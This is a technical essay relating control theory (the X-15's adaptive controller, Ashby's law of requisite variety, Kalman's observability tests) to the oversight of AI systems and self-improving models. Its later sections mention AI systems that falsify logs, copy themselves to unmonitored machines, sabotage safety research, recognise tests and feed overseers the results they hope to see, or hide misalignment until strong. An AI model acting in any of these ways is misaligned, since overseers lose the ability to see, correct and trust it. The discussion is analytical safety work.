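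### A gain changer for a rocket plane

An adaptive controller measures how its own loop is behaving and adjusts its parameters, such as the gain, in response. A fixed controller, such as Watt's governor, always follows the same rule.

A fixed gain suits an aircraft poorly if it flies in both dense and very thin air. The force of the air on a control surface is proportional to the dynamic pressure, which is half the air's density times the square of the speed. If the dynamic pressure rises tenfold, so does the loop gain, unless the controller cuts its own gain to a tenth. Engineers can prepare a table of gains for different speeds and altitudes, but this requires good aerodynamic data and reliable air sensors.

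The X-15, an American rocket plane flown from 1959 to 1968, was a severe test for adaptive control. It reached 354,200 feet, where the air was too thin for its control surfaces to have much effect. The third of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the pilot used the stick to command a rate of rotation, and the system moved the surfaces to reduce the difference between that rate and the actual one. Meanwhile, it raised the gain until the loop was on the verge of instability and the surfaces began a small, rapid oscillation, a mild form of the hunting that engine builders had spent a century trying to eliminate. The system used the size of this oscillation to adjust the gain, lowering it when the oscillation passed a preset limit.

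The system worked well for most of its 65 flights. In a simulator, it made the X-15 flyable with aerodynamic faults that would otherwise have made the aircraft uncontrollable. During actual re-entries, the system damped the aircraft's swings earlier than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s did. Pilots rated the two kinds of controller about equally in most other phases of flight. Eight electronic components failed over the programme without affecting performance in flight, and only the maintenance technicians discovered the failures. A surviving channel could raise its gain to make up for a lost one, which was good engineering but also meant that the pilot could not feel that something had gone wrong.

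The size of the oscillation indicated the gain only indirectly. Turbulence, electrical noise or quick stick movements could look like oscillation, and the system then cut the gain too far. Slack in the mechanical controls could hide the oscillation until the gain was too high. A large command could also drive the surfaces at their top speed of 26 degrees a second, which masked the small signal and raised the gain when it should have come down. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and on two flights pitch control used all their available movement, briefly leaving the pilot with no roll control.

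### 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft to 266,000 feet on its last flight, according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*. The times below come from a later re-analysis, Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from its carrier aircraft at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wing-tip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for nearly three minutes |
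| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, during which the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 10:33:05 | He takes manual control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him he is a little high but in "real good shape" |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin, upside down in a 45-degree dive |
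| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams came out of a spin at about five times the speed of sound, but seven seconds later the controller became unstable, and the aircraft broke up, killing him. In thin air the MH-96 normally raised its gain to the maximum because the control surfaces had so little effect. In the dive their effect returned within seconds, and the gain had to fall just as fast. According to NASA's 1971 account, saturation in one axis took away control in the other, so the motions left over from the spin continued until they broke the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the controller's oscillation itself.

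The re-analysis attributes the loss of the aircraft to more than the controller. Managers had not required environmental tests of the wing-tip experiment, which arced in flight and left Adams without reliable control until the arcing stopped. Ground controllers saw erratic data from the aircraft, and one noticed that it disagreed with the radar, but they let the flight go on. The re-analysis concludes that they could very likely have saved the aircraft by ending the mission then.

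The main attitude instrument had two modes, and Adams moved the controls as if he had mistaken one for the other. He did not correct the drift of the nose. He also seems to have forgotten to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control, under what the re-analysis calls an extremely high workload. Switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation. The original investigators had speculated that he was disoriented, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experiments.

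*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal flight accident on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. One accident is weak evidence that adaptive controllers are less safe. The three X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the adaptive MH-96, so if both kinds of controller had been equally safe, a single fatal accident would still have had a one in three chance of happening on the aircraft with the MH-96. How the MH-96 failed is more informative, because engineers already knew that it tended to oscillate near its maximum gain.

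### Stable on paper

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable from any starting point. Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these proofs assumed the designer knew the system's relative degree, which fixes how far its output lags behind its input at very high frequencies. Real machines do not meet this assumption, because any small, fast part that the model leaves out adds more lag, as stray capacitance did in Nyquist's amplifier.

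In their best-known example the designer believes that the control u acts directly on the output y:

dy/dt = −y + 2u

In fact it acts through a fast intermediate part v:

d²v/dt² + 30 dv/dt + 229v = 229u

dy/dt = −y + 2v

If u is steady, v soon equals u, and disturbances in v die away about fifteen times as fast as those in y. Leaving v out looks harmless. Now close the loop with u = −ky. In the designer's model the only root is −(1 + 2k), so the loop is stable at any positive gain. With v included, the characteristic equation is

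n³ + 31n² + 259n + 229 + 458k = 0

and Maxwell's condition for a cubic requires 31 × 259 to be greater than 229 + 458k, so k must be below about 17. The designer wants the loop to respond three times as fast as the system does alone, which takes a k of only 1. A fixed controller with that gain would have an enormous margin.

The adaptive controller can use up the whole margin. Its rule multiplies the error e by a measured signal w and adds up the result over time, which in simplified form is

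dk/dt = γwe

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the error dies away, k settles. But suppose that w contains a wave c sin ωt and e contains a wave a sin ωt that never dies away. The product of the two averages ac/2, so k keeps climbing at γac/2. With γ and c equal to 1 and a equal to 0.1, it rises by 0.05 a second and gets from 1 to 17 in a little over five minutes. (The size of the waves would change along the way, so this is only a rough figure.) A small, bounded error can therefore produce a correction without any bound, which is why Rohrs and colleagues say that the adjustment mechanism has infinite gain.

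Such an error can come from a command that varies too fast for the real system to follow as the model predicts, or from a persistent disturbance, such as mains hum or a constant sensor offset. No value of k would remove the error, but the rule keeps adjusting k anyway. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the algorithms, used as published, were likely to produce unstable control systems.

Other researchers responded by developing what became robust adaptive control. One idea was to vary the commands enough for the controller to learn the right parameters. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that this helps, but warned that the controller may still tolerate only an extremely small modelling error, and that the variation has to be at low frequencies. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) gives a condition for adaptation to be stable when the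 parameters change slowly. Engineers can also stop the adaptation when the error is small, or weakly pull the parameters back towards a starting value.

Another method, projection, keeps the parameters inside fixed limits. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues still describe robustness to missing dynamics as a long-standing problem, and use projection to solve it for linear systems whose whole state the controller can measure. In the example above, a ceiling of 10 on k would stop the drift well short of 17, but a designer who does not know about v would have difficulty choosing that ceiling. Adaptive control was attractive because it required less knowledge of the system, but its safeguards require the designer to know more about it.

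Åström asks in his lecture slides why adaptive control never "really" made it while auto-tuning succeeded. An auto-tuner experiments briefly on a process, chooses the controller's settings, and then leaves them fixed. One common type finds the critical gain by setting up a small oscillation, much as the MH-96 did. I suspect auto-tuning did better largely because an engineer can check settings that stay fixed.

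### AI systems that keep learning

Developers mostly treat language models like auto-tuned controllers. They train a model, test it, and freeze its weights until the next version. If the weights kept changing in use, last month's tests would be weaker evidence about today's model. The fixed X-15 controllers could also fail, but their gains changed between the test and the flight only if a pilot changed them.

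Rohrs's results do not apply directly to such a model, because they concern particular algorithms controlling linear systems, but the arithmetic is similar. When a single artificial neuron learns by gradient descent, the usual training method, each weight changes by the error times the input, and the neuron then multiplies the new weight by the input to produce its output. The algorithms Rohrs studied follow the same sequence of multiplying, adding up and multiplying again. If a chatbot learned continuously from its users' ratings, and the users always rated flattery slightly too high, that constant bias could keep pushing the weights in one direction.

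That drift would become the kind of instability Rohrs described only if the chatbot's answers also affected later ratings, after some delay, and this effect grew stronger as the weights changed. Developers could measure whether this happens. Without such a loop, the chatbot might just get steadily worse, without swings.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies ultrastability to AI agents more directly. It proposes a science of "agent cybernetics" that turns six ideas from classical cybernetics, including Ashby's law of requisite variety, into design principles. The third principle concerns goal drift. During a long task, error messages, tool results and old plans accumulate in the text an agent works from, and the original instructions make up less and less of it. A coding agent may end up making the next test pass while breaking something the user asked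 for at the start.

The proposed remedy has two loops. Every 20 to 50 steps, the fast loop shows the agent the original specification again, along with lists of finished work, remaining work and failing requirements. If the list of failures has not shrunk after several checks, the slow loop reformulates the goal, splits it into new parts or asks a person.

In Ashby's homeostat, the second loop changed the connections but left the 45-degree limit fixed. Wang and colleagues' slow loop changes the permitted region itself, so an agent that cannot satisfy its instructions could succeed by changing them. Asking a person avoids this as long as the person chooses the new goal, but it is only one of the options Wang and colleagues list.

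The delay matters too. With a check every 50 steps and three failed checks needed to start the slow loop, an agent would work for at least 150 steps before the loop began to review its approach. Ashby knew that his machine could fail either by ending a trial too soon or by continuing it too long, so he had to build in a suitable interval.

Wang and colleagues' case for this design consists of an analogy and a plausible account of how agents fail. They represent the permitted region with a mathematical symbol but do not say how to measure an agent's distance from its edge. Coding comes closest to providing a measurement because tests either pass or fail, but a program can pass every test and still not be what the user wanted. The reminder could be useful even if the comparison with Ashby is loose. Researchers could test whether it helps by giving agents the same long tasks with a reminder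 every 20 steps, every 50 steps or never, and counting how often the finished program meets the original specification.

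## Requisite variety and human oversight

Ashby's homeostat found its settings by trying one after another. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he asked how many different responses a regulator needs, regardless of how it finds them. People now use his answer, the law of requisite variety, to argue that human oversight of AI must fail. The law supports that argument only under certain conditions, which are easy to overlook.

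### Counting responses

Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table. The disturber picks a row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the outcome is the entry where the row and column meet.

A greenhouse heater might have three settings, which add 5, 13 or 21 degrees. There are 12 kinds of night, which without heat would leave the greenhouse 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 24 degrees too cold. Each entry below is the final temperature relative to the set point, with the closest result for each night in bold.

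| Degrees too cold without heat | Low (+5) | Medium (+13) | High (+21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **+3** | +11 | +19 |
| 4 | **+1** | +9 | +17 |
| 6 | **−1** | +7 | +15 |
| 8 | **−3** | +5 | +13 |
| 10 | −5 | **+3** | +11 |
| 12 | −7 | **+1** | +9 |
| 14 | −9 | **−1** | +7 |
| 16 | −11 | **−3** | +5 |
| 18 | −13 | −5 | **+3** |
| 20 | −15 | −7 | **+1** |
| 22 | −17 | −9 | **−1** |
| 24 | −19 | −11 | **−3** |

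The gardener gets four different temperatures, and no choice of settings could leave fewer. With only three settings for twelve nights, the gardener must use at least one setting on four or more nights. No number occurs twice in a column, so those nights must end at different temperatures. In general, r disturbances met by c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. To reach the same temperature every night, the gardener needs at least twelve settings.

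Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and usually measured it by its logarithm. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

For the greenhouse, this is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. Ashby pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment, because it is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table. No invention can overturn it, but a real situation may not match the table.

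The main condition is that each response sends different disturbances to different outcomes. Suppose instead that double glazing makes the nights behave alike in pairs, so every number occurs twice in its column. The minimum number of outcomes then falls from four to two. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this kind of passive protection "buffering". Ashby's example was a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of blow to the same harmless result. A fencer without armour has to parry each thrust differently.

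Having enough responses does not guarantee a good result either. A heater with 12 settings, from 30 to 52 degrees in steps of 2, could bring the greenhouse to exactly the same temperature every night, but that temperature would be 28 degrees too hot.

### Regulators as channels

The responses also have to depend on the disturbances. A gardener who picks a setting by rolling a die uses all three settings and removes none of the variety. Ashby covered this case with entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which takes account of how often each possibility occurs. Under a condition that matches the one about columns,

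H(O) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)]

Here H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. The bracket is the information that the response carries about the disturbance (Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso, 2015, *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*). This information is zero for the gardener with the die.

A regulator can't remove more variety than it can carry as a communication channel. Ashby equated this limit with Shannon's theorem that a channel used to correct a noisy message can remove only as much noise as it can carry information.

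In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute, at two bits a letter, for eight hours a day. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's manoeuvres have a variety of 10 million. He can give orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, or 360,000 bits. Both channels are too small for him to counter every manoeuvre, although he may not need to.

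### Does a good regulator need a model?

People often quote the claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) alongside the law of requisite variety. Conant and Ashby assumed that a system enters each of its states with a fixed frequency and that the regulator picks a response in each state. They counted regulators as most successful if they left the least entropy in the outcomes, and proved that the simplest of these always gives the same response to the same state.

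The proof shows that any other regulator could be improved or simplified. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Across all states, A happens 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, so the entropy of the outcomes is 0.88 bits. If the regulator chose A more often in that one state, so that the totals became 80 and 20 per cent, the entropy would fall to 0.72 bits, so the original regulator was not the best. In the best regulator, all the responses used in a given state must lead to the same outcome, so using only one of them is simpler and works equally well.

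Conant and Ashby used "model" to mean this kind of rule, which assigns a response to each state. The gardener's rule sorts 12 kinds of night into three groups, so it is a model of the weather in their sense. If one setting were always best, a heater stuck on that setting would also be a model.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper might have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he had seen. Readers expect a model to reconstruct how a system works from limited evidence. In Conant and Ashby's proof, the regulator has direct access to the system's state and can count as a model by copying that state to its output. The blog post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* similarly concludes that the theorem is correct but trivial.

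Researchers in artificial life have also built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept this but show that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having a model. The result concerns how we may describe the regulator, so an engineer who opened it up might find nothing that looks like a model.

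Wentworth also worked out when a regulator must store a model of the system it regulates. An example is a ship's officer who writes a note for the next watch without knowing what problem will come up. The note has to be as short as possible and still allow the best decision about any problem. If every difference in what the officer's observations imply about the ship would change the best decision about some possible problem, the note must encode the probabilities of the ship's possible states and nothing else. The result does not apply to a thermostat, which has only one problem and need not carry anything forward. It is more relevant to an overseer who cannot predict the next fault, though no real overseer makes perfect decisions from the shortest possible notes.

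### The internal model principle

Control theory has a stricter result, which Wikipedia credits to B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham in 1976. If a controller must eliminate the error from a persistent disturbance even when the engineer has the system's parameters slightly wrong, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance inside its feedback loop.

Suppose an error x obeys dx/dt = u + d, where u is the control and d is the disturbance. If d is constant, integral action eliminates the error, as it did in Jenkin's governor. An integrator with no input holds its value, just as a constant disturbance does, so it is the internal model of the disturbance.

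If d swings like sin ωt, an integrator is not enough. With ω equal to 1, proportional control, u = −kx, leaves the error swinging by 0.71 when k is 1 and by 0.10 when k is 10. To eliminate the swing, the controller needs an oscillator tuned to the same frequency:

d²z/dt² + ω²z = x

u = −kx − β dz/dt

Any error left at that frequency would drive the oscillator at resonance, and its swings would grow without limit. Maxwell's condition for a cubic shows that the loop is stable for any positive k and β, so this growth cannot happen. The error must therefore die away, while the oscillator keeps cancelling the disturbance.

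The internal model principle and the good regulator theorem refer to different kinds of model. Francis and Wonham's model describes the disturbance, and an engineer can find it inside the controller. Conant and Ashby's describes the regulated system and may be only a pattern in the regulator's behaviour. Wikipedia obscures this important difference by treating the principle as the theorem restricted to differential equations. The principle is hard to apply to overseeing AI because nobody has an equation that generates an AI system's faults.

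### Systems more complex than their controllers

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He granted that a program for noughts and crosses is fully controllable, but he used the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, as his test. He thought partial safety is not enough where human survival is at stake.

Ashby's law seems to offer a short proof of that conclusion:

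1. A regulator needs a different response for each disturbance.
2. A system more complex than its controller can do more things than the controller has responses for.
3. The controller therefore cannot keep the system under control.

Ashby wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, considered as regulation, amounted to "just 1 man-power", though he left the claim to be tested later.

The law of requisite variety applies only to disturbances that would change the variable someone wants to hold steady, but the second step of the argument includes everything the system can do. By that reasoning, a thermostat could not heat a room, because an ordinary room contains more than 10²⁷ molecules of air and the thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. But the householder wants to control the temperature, and a vast number of arrangements of the molecules give the same temperature. The thermostat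 also has more than two responses over time. If it can switch every five minutes, it has 4,096 possible patterns in an hour.

Ashby later made the general point in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that the variety of disturbances makes a system difficult to regulate, and that its size is usually irrelevant in itself. Large systems tend to have more disturbances because each part can start in an unknown state and may be exposed to the outside world. An ecologist with limited capacity may then have to choose between controlling viral and bacterial infections.

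The AI researcher Beren Millidge has objected to the argument from complexity because controllers are often much simpler than what they control. Watt's governor, for example, was far simpler than the engine it controlled. The objection refutes the general claim, but it does not show that people can control any complex system, because the governor's task was easy. The governor controlled one variable, which its balls measured directly, and the loads from the polishing machines were not chosen to defeat it.

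Suppose the regulator in Ashby's game has no good answer to one row. If the weather determines the row, that one might come up once in ten years, but a capable AI system that opposed its overseers would choose it at the first opportunity.

People can also have a regulator supply the variety. Ashby showed that whoever sets the target of a perfect regulator has complete control of the outcome. For example, a householder turns a dial a few times a year, and the thermostat compensates for changes in the weather. But if the regulator is an AI system that might be faulty, any faults become disturbances that somebody else has to deal with.

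Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, turn Ashby's law into a test for companies that use AI agents. A company passes if the variety of its human overseers, multiplied by the gain from their tools, is at least as large as the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. They conclude that unaided human oversight fails "structurally", and that oversight under the EU's AI Act will be a formality unless companies pass this test.

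Like the argument from complexity, the test wrongly counts harmless behaviour too. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 different actions a day, ten of which would damage customers' records, and a reviewer can allow or block each action. Every blocked action has the same effect on the records, which is none, so the condition about columns fails and two responses are enough to protect the records. If the reviewer always blocked the right ten, the decisions would carry only about 114 bits of information a day.

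The hard part is finding those ten, because the reviewer may have to understand all 10,000 actions, and Ashby's law doesn't measure how hard an action is to understand. The reviewer also has to block an action before it does damage, and blocking it has to be safe, which it might not be if the agent were halfway through moving a hospital's records. Telukunta and colleagues are therefore probably right that reviewers need better tools, even if their inequality doesn't prove it.

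### Setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control of AI rarely define control. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so nobody controls the sunrise. They give four requirements:

- the ability to set goals and change them
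- a working control loop that senses, decides and intervenes
- requisite variety
- parts whose goals fit together and serve the overall goal

This definition depends on what people can achieve, whether or not they control the AI itself. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, AI-generated fake evidence could swamp a court, increasing the disturbances it has to handle. If the court's staff came to rely on AI and lost their skills, the court would also have fewer ways to respond. Both changes raise the minimum in Ashby's formula.

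Chin and colleagues also distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard but set so that it never runs at full power. Similarly, an off switch that no manager would dare to use adds nothing to a company's effective variety.

They use "variety" more loosely than Ashby did. They say that a heater too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety, but in Ashby's table a more powerful heater changes the entries without adding a column. The distinction matters for oversight because giving an overseer more sanctions does not help if every one of them is too weak.

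A bigger problem is that they let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as plausible. People who lowered their ambitions whenever a machine got in the way could keep achieving their goals and seem to be in control, like the reservoir keeper who repaints the mark. Chin and colleagues do count losing the ability to set goals in one area as a partial loss of control, but applying that criterion requires an independent view of which goals people should be able to set.

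### Overseers in layers

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies the safety of complex systems, treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organisation and the bodies that regulate it. A 2026 essay named after her book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies her model to AI. It argues that a disaster never has a single root cause. Even a sudden explosion follows failures by several people and processes that should have prevented it.

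In this model, the company that runs an AI agent monitors it, managers oversee the company's staff, and regulators, courts and the public oversee the managers. Each of these controllers must be able to sense what is happening, understand it, decide and act. A company that relies on logs can no longer sense what the agent is doing if someone falsifies the logs or the agent copies itself to a computer the company does not monitor. A regulator may get accurate reports but have too few analysts to understand them.

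Spreading the work like this partly answers the worry that no overseer has enough variety, because no single person has to deal with everything. But delays are longer at higher levels of oversight. Leveson warns that safety standards can take years to write and may lag behind the technology.

The essay's main addition to Leveson's model is that a capable AI system can act on the people and institutions meant to control it. It could mislead users, influence a law or sabotage the research that is supposed to make it safe. Even a harmless system could weaken oversight by replacing researchers, leaving fewer people to notice and report problems. One cause could therefore weaken several layers at once. The essay describes where oversight might fail but does not estimate how likely these failures are.

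### What a judge has to see

Developers increasingly use one language model to judge the work of another. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) treats such a judge as a regulator and varies what it can see. It uses Conant and Ashby's distinction between regulators that sense only the error and regulators that sense its cause. For example, a cow's brain responds when its blood cools, but its skin senses a cold wind first, so the cow can start making heat before its blood temperature falls. A judge that sees only an answer is like a cow that can sense only its blood temperature, because it has no access to the cause of an error.

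In Kumar and colleagues' main experiment, two language models answered requests that came with constraints, such as a required format or length. A judge criticised each answer, the model revised it, and a program checked how many constraints the new version met. On a sample of 300 answers, the researchers showed the judge none of the constraints, a random 63 per cent of them, or all of them. The share of constraints met fell by 12.0 percentage points when the judge was shown none, rose by 4.2 with the random selection, and rose by 4.8 with all of them. Showing the judge 63 per cent of the constraints therefore gave most of the benefit of showing it the full list.

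Showing the judge more constraints gives it more information about what counts as a good answer, so this is only loosely a test of requisite variety. The gain was also modest. On the same sample, telling the model to revise its answer without giving it any criticism raised the share by 5.9 points.

Across all 1,080 answers, criticism from a judge that saw only the answer led the models to fix 90 constraint violations and introduce 331 new ones. Models told only to revise fixed 98 and introduced 56. When the judge could see the user's request but not the constraints, acting on its reports still lowered the share of constraints met by 8.0 percentage points.

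Kumar and colleagues also varied the form of the report. A score from 1 to 5, which carries at most 2.32 bits, gave a gain of 3.6 points, and free text gave 5.9. The judge's list of constraints the answer had broken gave only 1.3, because it wrongly included 60.5 per cent of the constraints the answer had met. An accurate list from the checking program gave 7.4. More detailed reports helped only if they were accurate, and Kumar and colleagues call Ashby's limit on capacity "necessary but far from sufficient".

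Their results are more encouraging about overseers who are weaker than the systems they check. In a test of finding errors in answers based on source documents, the most capable judge scored 0.217 without the source (1 is perfect), while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source found 98 per cent as many errors as with the whole source. As with the thermostat, most of the available detail had little effect on the variable of interest.

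These results support showing judges the right material more than they support Ashby's theory. Kumar and colleagues tested 81 predictions they had written down beforehand, and only 32 met the standard they had set. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from the theory failed. The judges also had an advantage that overseers of advanced AI may lack. The evidence the judges needed already existed in a document or a list, and the experimenters knew which one to give them.

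## What can be observed and corrected in an AI system

The judges in Kumar and colleagues' experiments could find most errors once someone gave them the right document. But sometimes no measurement contains the evidence an overseer needs. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced an exact test for whether the available measurements are enough to reveal a problem, and a matching test for whether a controller can correct it.

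### Kalman's two tests

Kalman described a machine by its state, a list of numbers that, with the future inputs, determines what the machine will do. For a ship, these might be its heading and rate of turn. A system is observable if an engineer can work out its state from a finite record of its inputs and outputs. It is controllable if some input can move it from any state to any other in a finite time.

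Suppose the state q has n numbers, u is the input, y is what the sensors read, and A, B and C are grids of fixed numbers:

dq/dt = Aq + Bu

y = Cq

To test observability, an engineer stacks C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into a matrix. As the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) explains, the system is observable exactly when this matrix has full rank, meaning it has n independent rows. The test for controllability applies the same rank condition to the matrix formed by placing B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side.

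Here is a system with two parts that fails both tests:

dx/dt = −x + u

dz/dt = 0.1z

The sensor reads only x, and the input reaches only x. C is (1, 0) and CA is (−1, 0), so the second row is a multiple of the first and the observability matrix has rank 1 instead of 2. Suppose x and z both start at 1 and the controller sets u = −x. After 50 time units, x is far too small for any instrument to detect, while z has grown to e⁵, or about 148. Every entry in the log looks perfect, and neither a longer recording nor a better filter would reveal the growth in z.

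The hidden fault in the argument about the corrigibility basin was of this kind. An engineer could find it in advance with Kalman's test, but only after including z in the equations. Someone who knew only about x would write just the first equation, and the system it describes would pass both tests.

The table shows what happens if the input also reaches z, so that dz/dt = 0.1z + u, or if the sensor reads the sum of the two parts.

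| Input reaches | Sensor reads | Observable | Controllable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | no | no | z grows unseen |
| x | x + z | yes | no | the engineer can see z growing but cannot stop it |
| x and z | x | no | yes | corrections to x disturb z unseen |
| x and z | x + z | yes | yes | a suitable controller can bring both to zero |

In the second row, a controller that holds the reading x + z at zero makes x equal to −z, so both parts grow without limit while the reading stays at zero. The engineer can still detect this from the input, which must grow as −1.1z. This is a reason to record the control effort as well as how good the result looks.

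The third row shows a worse case, in which x starts at 1 with no hidden error, and again u = −x. The visible error soon disappears, but the corrections that remove it create a hidden error by pushing z off zero, and after 50 time units z is about −71.

Some hidden parts are harmless. If z obeyed dz/dt = −0.1z, it would decay to zero, so an engineer who only wants stability needs to observe and control just the parts that don't decay by themselves.

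A yes-or-no test can also be misleading. A sensor that reads x + 0.001z passes, but if its noise is about 0.1, z has to reach about 100 before its contribution to the reading is as large as the noise. If z starts at 1, that takes 46 time units. Engineers therefore also use a graded measure, the Gramian, which adds up how strongly each part of the state affects the outputs over time. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) adapts this idea to Mamba, a family of language models that carry forward a memory of the text as a list of numbers. Its "influence score" estimates how much one token, a word or piece of a word, affects all later outputs.

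Other researchers have built Mamba models in standard forms that make the memory observable and controllable. *When control meets large language models* reports that this improved the models' predictions and training efficiency. Kalman's ideas fit these models unusually well because the designers wrote the state equation themselves. But the state is a memory of the text so far, so an engineer could recover every number in it and still not know whether the model would mislead a user.

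### The rocket that nobody steers

In February 2025 Beren Millidge argued that people who worry about self-improving AI have neglected feedback. A common view in the field is that developers must give such a system almost exactly the right values before it starts to improve itself, because they will not get another chance. Millidge compares this to a world where people have rockets but have never thought of steering them in flight. Engineers there aim at Mars as carefully as they can, but turbulence and uneven thrust push the rocket off course. On a straight flight of 500 million kilometres, an error of a thousandth of a degree produces a miss of about 8,700 kilometres, more than the diameter of Mars. Physicists in this world could correctly prove that no initial aim will ever be good enough, but a rocket that corrected its course along the way could still reach Mars.

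Steering an AI system through self-improvement would take four things:

- sensors, such as behavioural tests and tools for reading a model's internal workings, which between them cover the many independent ways its values could shift
- actuators, such as further training or direct changes to the model's activity, which reliably push in the intended direction even if nobody knows exactly how far
- a target, with some way to calculate the distance from it
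- a short delay between a fault and its correction

Millidge thinks the delay may be easier to deal with in AI than in most engineering because developers, unlike engineers controlling a falling rocket, could pause the system after each round of improvement and test it for as long as they liked.

Suppose each round multiplies any error in the system's values by 1.2. An error of 1 then grows to 237 after 30 rounds. If developers remove half the error before each round, the error instead shrinks by 40 per cent a round. Even if each round also adds a new error of 1, the total levels off at 2.5, whatever the starting error. The developers don't need to know where the new errors come from.

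If the developers' measurement is wrong by a constant amount b, the same correction drives the error to 1.5 times b in the opposite direction. Even removing the whole measured error each time leaves an error of 1.2 times b. Feedback can compensate for a bad starting point or a poor model of the system, but not for a constant error in the measurement.

The main objection to the essay is that nobody has an agreed measure of how well aligned a system is. One critic added that with a reliable measure, developers could simply train the model on it and would have little use for control theory. That goes too far, because training takes time and has side effects, and the next round of improvement would disturb the result again. But the critic is right that measuring alignment is the hardest of the four requirements.

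Millidge expects AI systems to be almost completely observable in theory, because developers will have their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), activations and code. This is correct in Kalman's sense, since developers can read the whole state directly. But they want to predict how a system will act in new situations, and for that they must also work out what behavior these numbers will produce. Millidge concedes that this will probably take major advances in interpretability.

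Critics also replied that the usual pessimistic argument does not depend on small errors growing. In that argument, a system may have the wrong goals from the start and cooperate only while it is too weak to do anything else. Such a system would have a model of its controller. An AI system that recognised its tests, as Gillen expects capable ones to, could do something close to feeding its controllers the results they hope to see, whereas a rocket does not falsify the positions it sends to mission control.

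Millidge's plan starts with a model that is already fairly well aligned and corrigible, in the hope that the model will help with the corrections or at least not resist them. The plan is therefore a good way to handle gradual drift in such a model, but it offers much less protection against a model that starts out misaligned and hides it. Sudden jumps in ability would be a problem in either case, because a correction that worked on one version might be far too weak for the next, or change its behavior in the wrong direction.

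### Two frameworks

Two papers from June 2025 try to turn the general idea into a method. Elija Perrier's *Out of Control* proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers. The lowest are hardware and system software. Training is layer 5, the model's behaviour is layer 6, and the top layers deal with groups of AI systems and with society. For each layer, engineers would specify what they can measure and adjust. They would also have to check how a change in one layer affects the others, because badly chosen training data, for example, can defeat a good safety filter.

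Perrier illustrates the connection between layers 5 and 6 with a toy system. Let w be the list of a model's weights, u the training update, and y a single score for its behaviour, such as toxicity:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + noise

yₜ = cᵀwₜ + noise

The score is the sum of all the weights, each multiplied by a known number in c. A Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a state from noisy readings, estimates the weights from the scores. A controller then uses that estimate to choose the next update. This is the LQG design that Doyle examined. Perrier notes that the filter and the controller are provably optimal together.

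The example fails Kalman's own test. The weights change only through the updates and the noise, so A is the identity matrix and every row in the test is cᵀ. The rank is therefore 1, however many weights the model has. The score reveals only one combination of the weights, and noise in all the other directions accumulates undetected. After 10,000 updates, the typical drift in such a direction is 100 times the noise in a single update. The steady-state filter in the example does not exist unless the training noise is confined to one direction. A working version would need many more independent measurements, which Millidge's critics doubt anyone can obtain.

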